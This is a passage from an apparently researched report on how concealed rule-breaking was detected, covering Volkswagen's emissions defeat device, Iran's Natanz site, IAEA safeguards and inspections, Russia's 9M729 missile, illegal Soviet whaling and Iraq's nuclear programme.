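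For the road tests they connected a portable analyser to each car's exhaust and drove through cities, along motorways and up a mountain. They also took the Passat to Seattle and back, a trip of almost 4,000 kilometres. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported these emissions of nitrogen oxides:

| Car | Official laboratory test | Five road routes |
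|---|---|---|
| Jetta | about half the limit | 15–35 times the limit |
| Passat | just over a third of the limit | 5–20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | no result | at or below the limit, but about 10 times over it on the hilly route |

German first thought the car was faulty, while the testers suspected their equipment and kept recalibrating it, according to LSA Magazine (2016). The laboratory results made both explanations unlikely. A faulty car would probably have failed in the laboratory too, and the team had checked the portable analyser against California's instruments by measuring the Passat with both. The road tests also started with a warm engine, which should have lowered emissions because pollution controls work poorly when cold. The Jetta's emissions rose by 19–90% while it burned soot out of its filter, far too little to explain a fifteenfold excess.

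These results did not prove that anyone had cheated. Diesels often emit more when they accelerate or climb, as the BMW did. The Passat sometimes stayed within the limit when driven at a steady speed on flat motorway. Thompson and colleagues called the cars Vehicles A, B and C, and warned that their conclusions applied only to those three.

Three cars were enough to judge a fleet of about 590,000 because, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen had put the software in every diesel it sold in the United States. A careful road test of almost any of them could have revealed the problem, but the standard laboratory test would not have, even if the EPA had run it on hundreds more cars.

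### From a discrepancy to an admission

The university team presented its data at a workshop in March 2014. In May the ICCT sent the results to Volkswagen, the EPA and the California board. The board ran its own tests and, together with the EPA, asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. The company blamed driving patterns and technical faults. In December it announced a recall to update the cars' software. California retested some of the recalled cars in May 2015 and found them cleaner but still over the limit. One update from around 2014 had made the software better at recognising a test, by checking whether the steering wheel turned.

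Questioning Volkswagen achieved little while the company was willing to lie. In January 2015 the board refused to approve the group's larger diesels until Audi, the subsidiary that developed their engines, confirmed that the cars did not have the same problem. Audi's staff falsely assured the board of this on 24 March, and the board approved the cars the next day.

The regulators had more success when they threatened to block sales of Volkswagen's 2016 models. Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that would have kept the secret at a meeting with the board on 19 August 2015, but an employee disobeyed and told the officials that some cars treated their emissions differently on the rollers and on the road. On 3 September a supervisor admitted that Volkswagen had installed a "defeat device", the legal term for equipment that weakens pollution controls in normal driving. The EPA publicly accused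 Volkswagen on 18 September.

The first American cars with the software were 2009 models. The concealment period, from the start of 2009 to March 2014, was about five years, and the confirmation lag that followed was about 17 months. The researchers had the road measurements by May 2013, and using that date would make the concealment period almost a year shorter and the confirmation lag longer. March 2014 is the better date because by then they had checked the figures well enough to present them to other specialists.

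The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) gives the agency's reasons for missing the software: diesels were a very small share of American cars, Volkswagen had not disclosed the software as the rules required, and the agency relied entirely on standard tests. Outside experts told the inspector general that there had been no clear red flag.

That seems generous to the EPA, which in 1974 had accused Volkswagen of failing to disclose two devices that altered emission controls on about 25,000 cars. In 1998 it took action against seven makers of truck engines over defeat devices. It responded to similar cases involving cars that year by telling manufacturers to disclose and justify every such device, but a company that plans to cheat can leave a device out of its disclosure. The European road measurements gave the agency another reason to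 test emissions outside the laboratory.

Since 2015 the EPA has added road tests and unannounced variations on the laboratory test, which soon helped it identify undisclosed software in Fiat Chrysler diesels. The ICCT's original study therefore had a lasting effect on official testing, although the EPA could have done much the same work years earlier.

### The announcement about Natanz

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, held a press conference in Washington. Its spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, announced that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. The IAEA did not know about them at the time, according to Reuters.

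*Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (Jafarzadeh, 2002) places the Natanz site on the old road from Kashan, about 40 kilometres south-east of the city and opposite a named village. Jafarzadeh said that construction had begun two years earlier under the pretence of an anti-desertification project. He also gave the Tehran address of a front company that handled the work. He said that Iran was building a plant at Arak for heavy water, which some reactors need and which can therefore help a state produce plutonium.

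He was right about both locations, but his prepared text did not explain what Natanz was for. The group described it elsewhere as a plant for making reactor fuel. Albright and Hinderstein (2002), of the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research organization, used the group's information to find both sites and bought satellite images of them, as described in *Iran Building Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities*. In December they concluded from the buildings that Natanz was unlikely to be a fuel factory and more probably a plant for enriching uranium with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed. An enrichment plant can produce material for reactors or for bombs, so this made the discovery much more serious. Later accounts, including The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran*, credit the group with announcing an enrichment plant from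 the start.

Iran put off a visit by the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, until February 2003. By then Natanz had a pilot plant with more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in place, and a main plant that Iran expected to hold over 50,000 centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update* (2003). Iran confirmed that the opposition group had identified real nuclear sites but said they were for civilian use.

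In the same speech, Jafarzadeh also claimed that Iran could test a nuclear weapon within several years, which it did not do, and that it was among the region's largest producers of biological weapons. Finding a large building where he said it would be did not confirm these broader claims.

Natanz is also a borderline case of concealed regulated activity, because building an empty plant in secret may not have broken any rule. Iran had not accepted the Additional Protocol, and Albright and Hinderstein note that its older safeguards agreement required it to admit inspectors to a new facility only six months before nuclear material arrived. The investigation that followed found clearer violations. The Arms Control Association reported that in 2003 Iran admitted to carrying out uranium conversion experiments in the early 1990s. It had previously told the agency that it had done no such tests with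 nuclear material.

The Natanz site stayed hidden for about two years, if construction began when Jafarzadeh said, and confirming it took another six months. The conversion experiments stayed hidden for roughly a decade.

### Who told the opposition group?

The group said it had learned about the sites from its own network inside Iran. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported that the group cited sources in the Iranian government. But according to The Christian Science Monitor, many people believe that Israeli intelligence supplied the evidence. An intelligence service might prefer to publish through exiles because it could put pressure on Iran without revealing how it got the information.

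The text of the announcement leaves it unclear where the group got its information. It contains office gossip, such as a row between the atomic energy organisation and the local governor, whose staff could not find out what was going on at the site. A well-placed Iranian could have supplied this, but that person could also have been working for a foreign intelligence agency. The mistake about the plant's purpose might suggest that the group did not have a complete intelligence file, though an agency could have withheld some details. The group may also have combined information from several sources.

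If a foreign agency did know first, the concealment period ended before August 2002, and Natanz counts partly as an intelligence discovery. The press conference would still have been important, because it made the sites public and showed analysts where to aim satellites.

### Chinese missile silos in commercial images

American satellites photographed the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, when private researchers had no comparable way to look for it. In 2021, private researchers found three fields in northern China with room for 320 missile silos, far more than China was known to have.

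The search began with a short film on Chinese state media. Korda (2026) explains in *Eyes in the Sky* that his colleague Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, matched scenes from a military exercise to satellite images and found a training area where workers were building silos under inflatable domes, like those that cover tennis courts in winter. The domes protected the silos from the weather and hid them from satellites, but were easy to recognise. Korda and other researchers looked for more domes and found the three fields within about a month.

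The silos breached no treaty, because none limited how many China could build or required it to declare them. The case therefore has no concealment period and provides no evidence of how quickly outsiders catch violations. It does show that private observers can now find large construction projects that once only states could see.

Commercial satellite images have improved a great deal since 2010, when the best affordable ones showed details about one metre across. According to Korda, several companies now offer images at 25 centimetres or better, and others can photograph the whole globe every day at 50 centimetres. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and analysts can compare two radar images to see whether vehicles have disturbed a road. Some researchers already use satellite images to estimate the size of AI data centres.

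The American military quickly endorsed the discovery. It had probably known about the silos long before, according to a 2021 analysis in Good Authority, but may have kept quiet to protect its sources or avoid pressure for a tougher policy towards China. The analysis adds that China may have wanted people to see the silos, since many holes would make it harder to tell which contained missiles. If China was not trying very hard to hide them, their discovery in private images is weaker evidence about how well a state can hide things.

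### Uneven attention and interested accusers

Outsiders examine whatever interests them or their sponsors, so some activities get much more scrutiny than others. Short sellers and reporters exposed frauds at Wirecard, a German payments company, and Luckin Coffee, a Chinese café chain, but short sellers have little reason to study a company whose shares they can't short. Dyck and colleagues' fraud data also suggest that newspapers favour large cases. Satellite analysis takes years to learn, and Korda warns that images can be too expensive for individual researchers. He also worries about careless analysis and manipulated images.

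Successful detections are much easier to count than missed ones. A team that tests three compliant cars may publish an unremarkable report or none at all, and nobody knows how many researchers came close to a hidden activity and missed it. Volkswagen might have avoided detection for longer if the ICCT had chosen three other cars. The ICCT says that later research implicated many other manufacturers, and it estimated in 2025 that 16 million diesels with suspiciously high emissions were still on Europe's roads. High emissions alone do not prove that all of these cars have illegal software.

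An outsider's discovery, like some of the newspaper stories in the fraud data, may have begun with an employee's secret tip. This seems unlikely for Volkswagen, given the ICCT's hopes for clean diesels and the accident with the Mercedes, but it is a serious possibility for Natanz.

Many outside accusers also have motives of their own. The Iranian exiles wanted to bring down their government, and short sellers want a profit. Such motives are a reason to check an accusation, but the SEC's treatment of Markopolos shows the danger of ignoring an accusation because of them. Jafarzadeh's directions were useful because people who did not trust him could check them by buying a photograph of the site. According to Baragona (2003), Jafarzadeh's group named another suspected enrichment site near Tehran in February 2003, just before ElBaradei's visit, and said Iran had registered it as a watch factory.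 The group's success with Natanz made that claim worth investigating, but inspectors still had to find out what was inside.

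## Official inspectors and intelligence agencies

The IAEA, which has no spies or satellites of its own, was responsible for inspecting that watch factory. Its success depends largely on whether a state has told it where to look. Baker found no case of a state diverting a bomb's worth of material from a declared facility in about 50 years of full safeguards, but the agency repeatedly missed undeclared facilities.

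### Checking what a state declares

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons must report all its nuclear material to the IAEA. The agency plans its inspections around the amount it thinks a state would need for one bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so they can catch a diversion before the state finishes a weapon.

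Quick measurements of many containers should reveal whether a state has emptied a few of them. Detecting small removals from many containers requires precise measurements, but only of a random sample. Suppose a state has taken some material from one in ten containers in a large store. A random sample of *n* containers has a 1 − 0.9^*n* chance of including at least one of these, so the chance of catching the theft is 90% with 22 containers and 95% with 29. The agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detection for the most sensitive material. Critics argue that a bomb may need only a half to an eighth of the material the agency assumes, and that modern centrifuges can enrich uranium faster than the agency's schedule allows for.

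Checking everything a state has ever produced is harder. In 1993 South Africa announced that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The IAEA used old records to recalculate the daily output of the country's enrichment plant. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* reports that the result matched South Africa's declaration with an uncertainty of less than 25 kg, or about 5% of its highly enriched uranium. That uncertainty is small, but it is still roughly one bomb's worth. Larger programmes leave more room for error. The American reactors at Hanford made 76.4 tonnes of plutonium, so even an estimate accurate to 2% would leave about 1.5 tonnes in doubt, enough for some 190 bombs.

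### Why secret sites escaped notice

Comprehensive agreements gave inspectors few ways to find a site that a state had not declared. Baker collects explanations for this from experts, who mostly offer little evidence. The negotiators may have expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. They may have thought that few states could master all the steps from uranium ore to bomb material, or that no state would let inspectors roam freely. They also had no good method for finding hidden plants.

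Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while they had safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. None of these programmes produced a bomb before somebody exposed it or the government gave it up, though Iraq came close.

The IAEA could in theory demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but in practice governments accepted the demand only when the agency already had credible evidence of a violation. Often, only an inspection could provide that evidence. The agency did not demand one in Syria, even after Israel had bombed the suspected reactor.

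Finding a hidden store of weapons would be harder still. According to the National Academies, a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons, and their radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres, even without shielding. The surest way to find such a store is to be told by someone who knows about it.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

After the 1991 Gulf War revealed Iraq's programme, the IAEA began using powers it had neglected, such as environmental sampling. Governments then negotiated the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, although a state that says it can't provide access may offer another way to answer the inspectors'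 questions.

The new declarations make concealment riskier. If inspectors find an undeclared centrifuge workshop, the state has broken a rule even if the workshop contains no uranium, and it will struggle to explain why it hid the place.

Baker found no major failure of the protocol, but also hardly any attempts to defeat it. He knew of no state that had tried to build or run a secret plant for producing nuclear material while the protocol applied, and counted Iran as the only state to pursue a weapon under it. There are too few cases to tell whether the system is good or mediocre. A system that caught half of all violations would have a 50% chance of a perfect record after one violation and 12.5% after three. The record also omits any violation that nobody has discovered.

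States also choose whether to accept the protocol. By June 2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA. A government that plans to cheat has reason to stay out, so the lack of violations among members may partly reflect which states joined. The protocol may also have deterred some members from cheating, but nobody can tell how many.

Even where the protocol applies, the IAEA often can't rule out secret activity. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 137 states with both agreements. For 61 others, about 45% of the total, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared. That share was almost the same in 2021. Most of these states are probably hiding nothing, but the IAEA had not finished checking.

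### Iran, from old traces to lost access

Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, and again under the 2015 nuclear deal until February 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, the IAEA issued a "final assessment" of Iran's suspected weapons work in 2015, but it soon had to reopen the subject. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used the protocol to take samples at three undeclared sites and found man-made uranium particles at all three (IAEA 2025). Iran had extensively cleaned up a fourth site, Lavisan-Shian.

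When Baker wrote in 2023, nobody outside Iran knew how old these activities were. In May 2025 the agency concluded that three of the four sites had belonged to a secret, organised nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The inspectors had therefore found traces about 15 years or more after the programme ended. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* identifies the three sites as Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan. The agency also concluded that Iran had kept nuclear material or equipment from the programme at the fourth site, Turquzabad, from 2009 to 2018. Iran was applying the protocol for about the last two of those years.

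This makes the protocol's main test less reassuring than it looked. The power to take samples gave the agency solid evidence of old activity but didn't help it catch the programme while it was running. It mostly or entirely couldn't have, because Iran first applied the protocol only as the programme was ending.

Iran blamed the particles on sabotage. The IAEA saw no credible sign of an ongoing, organised secret programme, and American intelligence agreed, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*. On 12 June 2025, about six years after the first samples, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over the undeclared sites.

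Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency then withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. The agency and Iran agreed on new procedures in September, but Iran cancelled them in November. American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 halted inspections again.

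The agency estimates that on the day the bombing began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade. That stockpile contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's benchmark for one bomb. Inspectors had verified almost all of it, but they no longer know how much remains or where it is. They had relied on a continuous record from counts, seals and cameras, and turning the cameras back on would not be enough to restore that record.

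Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel complex where the agency thinks much of Iran's highly enriched uranium was stored. Commercial satellite images from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the complex, but the agency could not see what the vehicles carried.

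*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the agency's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country for the disruption confused the victim with the aggressor, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran could now move material unnoticed at sites that inspectors once monitored closely.

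### How a suspicion becomes a finding

Intelligence agencies usually provide the tips that lead inspectors to undeclared sites. Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. The agency did not find the sites mainly through its ordinary procedures in any of the four. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it relied mainly or entirely on intelligence tips. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers from the Security Council after the war.

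Inspectors and intelligence agencies complemented each other in North Korea. The IAEA's own samples from a declared plant revealed that the country's plutonium figures were false, but the agency needed American help to identify the hidden waste sites. Baker finds it convincing that American intelligence also told the IAEA about Natanz before the Iranian exiles held their press conference.

Governments still need inspectors, because an intelligence agency often can't publish its evidence and works for a state with interests of its own. Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's reactor only after Israel had destroyed it in 2007. Inspectors then looked for inconsistencies in Syria's account. Syria said it had bought one suspicious material to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as filtering acid. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very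 likely" been a reactor. This finding came about four years after Israel obtained photographs of the building, but other governments could rely on it without trusting Israel.

### Violations that governments keep quiet

Inspectors who depend on tips from governments learn only what those governments choose to share. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson found that the United States sometimes hid what it knew about other countries' nuclear weapons programmes, even though it wanted to stop such weapons from spreading.

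They explain this with a model in which a well-informed state discovers that a second state is breaking the rules, and a third might follow its example. The third state may want weapons to defend itself, or may conclude that breaking the rules is common and carries little penalty. If pressure can make the violator stop, or if the third state is unlikely to follow, the informed state should publicise the violation. If pressure won't work and publicity might start an arms race, it should keep quiet.

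Carnegie and Carson tested this against declassified American documents on 13 programmes. The United States concealed what it knew about five of them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. By 1969, American officials believed that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, thought public knowledge of the weapon would be almost as dangerous as the weapon itself, because Arab states might seek their own or ask for Soviet protection. Officials also doubted that Brazil would give in to pressure, but they thought its neighbours were unlikely to join a race and did not hide its programme.

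Of the five countries, only Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the United States kept quiet. Carnegie and Carson count the others because governments expected even non-members to avoid nuclear weapons, but Israel, India and Pakistan had never accepted the treaty's duties. The study is therefore better evidence of how governments handle intelligence than of how often they conceal treaty violations. Its findings are consistent with the Soviet germ-weapons case, in which Britain and the United States protested privately and told the public nothing for years.

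### Russia's 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which took effect in 1988, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001. After that, each side had to watch the other with satellites, radar and spies.

The United States says Russia began testing the 9M729, a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in 2008. American officials raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly called the missile a breach in July 2014. Russia at first said it did not know which missile they meant. It later acknowledged the 9M729 but denied that the missile broke the treaty. In January 2019 it gave the missile's maximum range as 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's limit. The United States left the treaty that August.

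If the American account is right, Russia concealed the violation for at most about five years, from the missile's first test to the private complaint. The period may have been shorter, since American agencies could have had good evidence before officials confronted Russia. The accusation came 26 years after the treaty took effect, but the missile did not exist for most of that time. The confirmation lag cannot be measured, because Russia never admitted a breach and no neutral body ruled on it. The accusation over the Krasnoyarsk radar was also unconfirmed until the Soviet Union admitted that violation.

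The early tests may not have looked illegal. American intelligence said that Russia fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed the long-distance tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Analysts could conclude that Russia was developing a banned weapon only by connecting the two sets of tests.

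Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was good enough. Russia did not finish testing until about two years after the first complaint, and by 2018 it had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet intermediate-range force before the treaty. The United States had enough warning to respond, but Russia didn't stop.

### How often intelligence agencies are wrong

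The researcher Alex Bollfrass compared Cold War estimates of foreign nuclear programmes by American, British, and West and East German intelligence. Writing in Good Authority, he reports that the American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while the German estimates were wrong half the time. He also reports that since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates.

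The 90% figure may overstate how well the agencies detect nuclear programmes. Most countries have never tried to build a bomb, and if 95 of 100 estimates concerned such countries, an analyst who always answered "no programme" would be right 95% of the time. The direction of the errors is more useful, because it suggests that when an agency is wrong about a nuclear programme, it has usually missed something.

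Estimates were less accurate for large, complex programmes and for those that relied on imports. The result for imports is surprising, since foreign suppliers and shipping records should create extra evidence. British and American intelligence were watching A.Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's purchasing network, and still underestimated Pakistan's progress.

Bollfrass also found that stricter IAEA inspections tended to coincide with better intelligence, even when inspectors checked only declared sites. A secret programme may need to borrow staff, equipment or material from the declared one, and inspectors make that harder to hide. But states with little to hide may be more willing to accept strict inspections, and those states would be easier to assess anyway.

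Iraq in 2003 was the major exception to the pattern of underestimates. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy aluminium tubes that most of them thought were for centrifuges. A claim that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons laboratories came mainly from one defector, who later admitted making it up.

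The agencies had some reason to be suspicious, because they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and Iraq had lied to inspectors about its biological weapons for years afterwards. That history made further accusations plausible, but it didn't prove them.

IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and investigated the tubes. Less than four months later, on 7 March 2003, ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that the tubes were probably for rockets. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks after his report. American investigators eventually reached the same conclusion as the IAEA.

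## Collapse, defeat and voluntary disclosure

Some concealment ends only when the people responsible lose power, lose a war or change their minds. Until then a government can punish staff who talk, keep inspectors away from important buildings and classify the records. A new government has less reason to protect its predecessor's secrets, and a defeated one may have to let inspectors in. A government that no longer wants a weapon may see the secret as a burden. Accidents such as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk can also expose a programme, but they rarely lead governments to open their archives.

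These cases show what the other detection channels missed. Once the true records are available, researchers can check who noticed the earlier clues and how they responded.

### Soviet whaling

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling took effect in November 1948. Under its rules, whalers had to respect catch limits, leave some species alone, and report the number, species, sex and length of the whales they killed. The Soviet Union had signed the convention but broke it from the start. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, compare its reports with the true catches:

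| Whales | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Antarctic sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Antarctic fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| North Pacific sperm | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| North Pacific right | 11 | 681 |
| All species, Antarctic | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| All species, North Pacific | 169,615 | 194,177 |

Overall, the fleets reported about two-thirds of the whales they killed, but only one in 18 of the Antarctic humpbacks. They also reported more fin whales than they caught. Ivashchenko and Clapham aren't sure why, but suggest that the reported catch may have had to match the amount of whale products. By the whaling commission's conversion, five humpbacks yield as much oil as four fin whales, so the fleets could have reported four extra fin whales for every five humpbacks they left out, and anyone who compared catches with oil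 would have seen no discrepancy.

The pressure to cheat came from state planners. Crews who met their production targets earned bonuses of 25–60% of their salary, and planners often set the next year's target at the level just achieved. In 1966, 73% of one fleet's catch broke the rules, and the fleet still missed its target.

False reports also led the commission to adopt a harmful rule. In the North Pacific, Soviet crews killed many undersized female sperm whales and reported males instead. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males. It lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to hunt females, which the Soviet fleets had already severely depleted.

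### What other whaling nations suspected

In the early 1950s foreign whalers saw Soviet ships hunting out of season. H. K. Salvesen, a prominent British whaler, tried to organise a boycott of the commission's 1954 meeting in Moscow. At meetings of whaling companies and officials in Norway in 1960, the Soviet Union was accused of voting for strict limits because it expected only its competitors to obey them.

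The decline in humpbacks provided better evidence. Two Soviet fleets killed about 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic between 1959 and 1961, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand soon closed for lack of whales. In 1963 the commission noted that data from three scientists it had asked to assess whale stocks showed a sharp rise in humpback deaths. Ivashchenko and Clapham think large illegal catches were the only plausible explanation.

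The three scientists also found that the Soviet figures looked wrong. Other countries' data showed a steady fall in the average length of whales and in the number caught for a given amount of effort, but the Soviet data followed no clear pattern. One of the three, Sidney Holt, recalls a Soviet captain telling him that the scientists "should not waste too much time" on the Soviet data. They left most of it out of their analysis. That was sensible for estimating whale stocks, but it meant that nobody investigated the strange figures.

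In 1965 another scientist reported a more specific clue. Researchers had fired identification tags into two humpback whales, and Soviet fleets had returned the tags as if they came from a sperm whale and a fin whale. He did not name the Soviet Union, and nobody followed up on his report.

No government made a formal accusation. Norway feared that the Soviet Union would leave the convention, and the commission had no procedure for reporting another country's violations. Ivashchenko and Clapham conclude that many people at the commission knew about the cheating but probably didn't know its scale.

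### Observers and disclosure

Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling ships in 1954, but they did not start work until 1972. The Soviet Union first refused to discuss the plan while some whaling countries were outside the convention, then wanted to wait until governments had ratified an agreement on catch shares, and later insisted on renegotiating those shares. It also asked for observers from communist countries only. Japan often helped delay the plan. Observers could have exposed extensive illegal whaling. According to a secret Soviet report from the early 1960s, 60% of the whales that Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken in violation of the rules.

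The final arrangement was weak, because Japanese observers sailed with Soviet fleets and Soviet observers with Japanese ones while the Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan. Some Japanese observers knew of illegal catches and went along with them, and Soviet crews deceived other observers. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how catcher boats radioed the factory ship before delivering a forbidden whale, so that someone could distract the observer for half an hour. The fleets illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the observer scheme's first year. Large-scale cheating nevertheless stopped in 1972, which suggests that even weak observation made a difference, although whales were also becoming scarce.

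Soviet biologists had recorded the true catches and complained about them in internal reports, but revealing those reports was illegal. In 1993, two years after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, described the illegal whaling to a conference of marine mammal scientists. The foreword to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the Soviet whaling biologist Berzin, puts the audience at 1,500. Researchers could then correct most of the false catch figures, largely because some biologists had saved secret material from the time, according to *Illegal Soviet Whaling* (2016).

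The concealment period was therefore about 45 years. The tags could justify ending it in 1965, but two wrong labels might have been a clerical mistake and did not show the scale. There was no confirmation lag, because Yablokov was a government adviser when he made the disclosure. The large illegal catches had ended about 21 years before the disclosure.

### Iraq's nuclear programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. They inspected not much more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). Other buildings there housed secret research on enriching uranium, as the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* explains.

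Iraq decided in late 1981 to enrich uranium for weapons, a few months after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) estimates that Iraq spent more than $1 billion on at least five methods. The main one was electromagnetic separation, in which large magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms so that lighter and heavier atoms land in different places. Published papers had described the method in detail, and the main equipment was not on export control lists.

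The United States had used such machines, called calutrons, to make bomb material in the 1940s and later abandoned them as slow and inefficient. The Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* reports that American analysts therefore discounted the idea that Iraq would build them. A physicist wrote on the Nuclear Weapon Archive that he had come across Iraq's interest in the technology in 1979 at CERN, the European physics laboratory. But he wrote this long after the discovery, when it was easier to see which clues had mattered.

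Newspapers had speculated for years about secret nuclear work in Iraq, but the IAEA had no hard information. In December 1990 the British defence minister Alan Clark told Parliament that Iraq's plant at Al-Qaim made fertiliser and could extract only "minute quantities" of uranium, though he may have known more than he said (Hansard, 1990). After the Gulf War Iraq declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported, some of which it had produced or processed at Al-Qaim.

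### What inspectors and defectors found

Iraq lost the Gulf War in February 1991, and resolution 687 covered its nuclear material as well as its germ weapons. The first IAEA team arrived in May. At Tuwaitha it found stripped buildings and signs of burned records, and someone had apparently scattered rubble to hide traces of earlier work. Iraq said its plant at Tarmiya made electrical transformers, but the inspectors noticed that the plant had needed far too much power for that.

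An Iraqi engineer who had fled after the war told American officials about the electromagnetic machines and said that large parts of the nuclear programme had survived the bombing. The American-led coalition had missed them during the war, even though it had strong reason to look for targets. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported his defection on 4 June, which annoyed officials who feared that Iraq would watch its remaining scientists more closely.

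Satellites or aircraft had meanwhile photographed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha just after the first inspectors left. The discs were magnets for the machines. A second team tracked them to a military camp, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. When the team arrived unannounced at another camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Their colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment.

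Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on 7 July but still denied working on a bomb. It kept denying this until September, when inspectors in Baghdad seized documents that included a progress report on weapon design. Iraqi authorities kept the inspectors in a car park for days because they refused to give the documents back.

Iraq's enrichment programme stayed hidden for about nine and a half years, but confirming it took only about a month. A defector exposed it, but he fled only after Iraq's defeat, and inspectors could check his account only because the Security Council had given them access that ordinary safeguards did not provide.

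### How close Iraq came to a bomb

Iraq was still years away from making enough bomb material itself. By Albright's account, the Tarmiya plant was at least a year behind schedule when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. It would have produced its first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium in 1992 at the earliest, and only if Iraq had found a supply of partly enriched uranium to feed the plant. With natural uranium, it would have taken until 1993 or later. The IAEA found no sign that Iraq ever produced more than a few grams of weapon-usable material.

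In August 1990 Iraq's leaders also ordered a crash programme to build one bomb within six months, using highly enriched uranium from declared reactor fuel. Inspectors visited only twice a year, so Iraq might have been close to finishing before they noticed the fuel was missing. The bombing stopped the work in January 1991, when it was several months behind schedule. Albright thinks Iraq could probably have completed a device between the summer and the end of 1991, though one small enough for a missile would have taken much longer.

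Inspectors with exceptional powers spent four years in Iraq without learning of the crash programme. They found out only after Hussein Kamel defected in August 1995, when Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents.

### South Africa's six bombs

President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament on 24 March 1993 that the country had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. It had also made the uranium core for a seventh.

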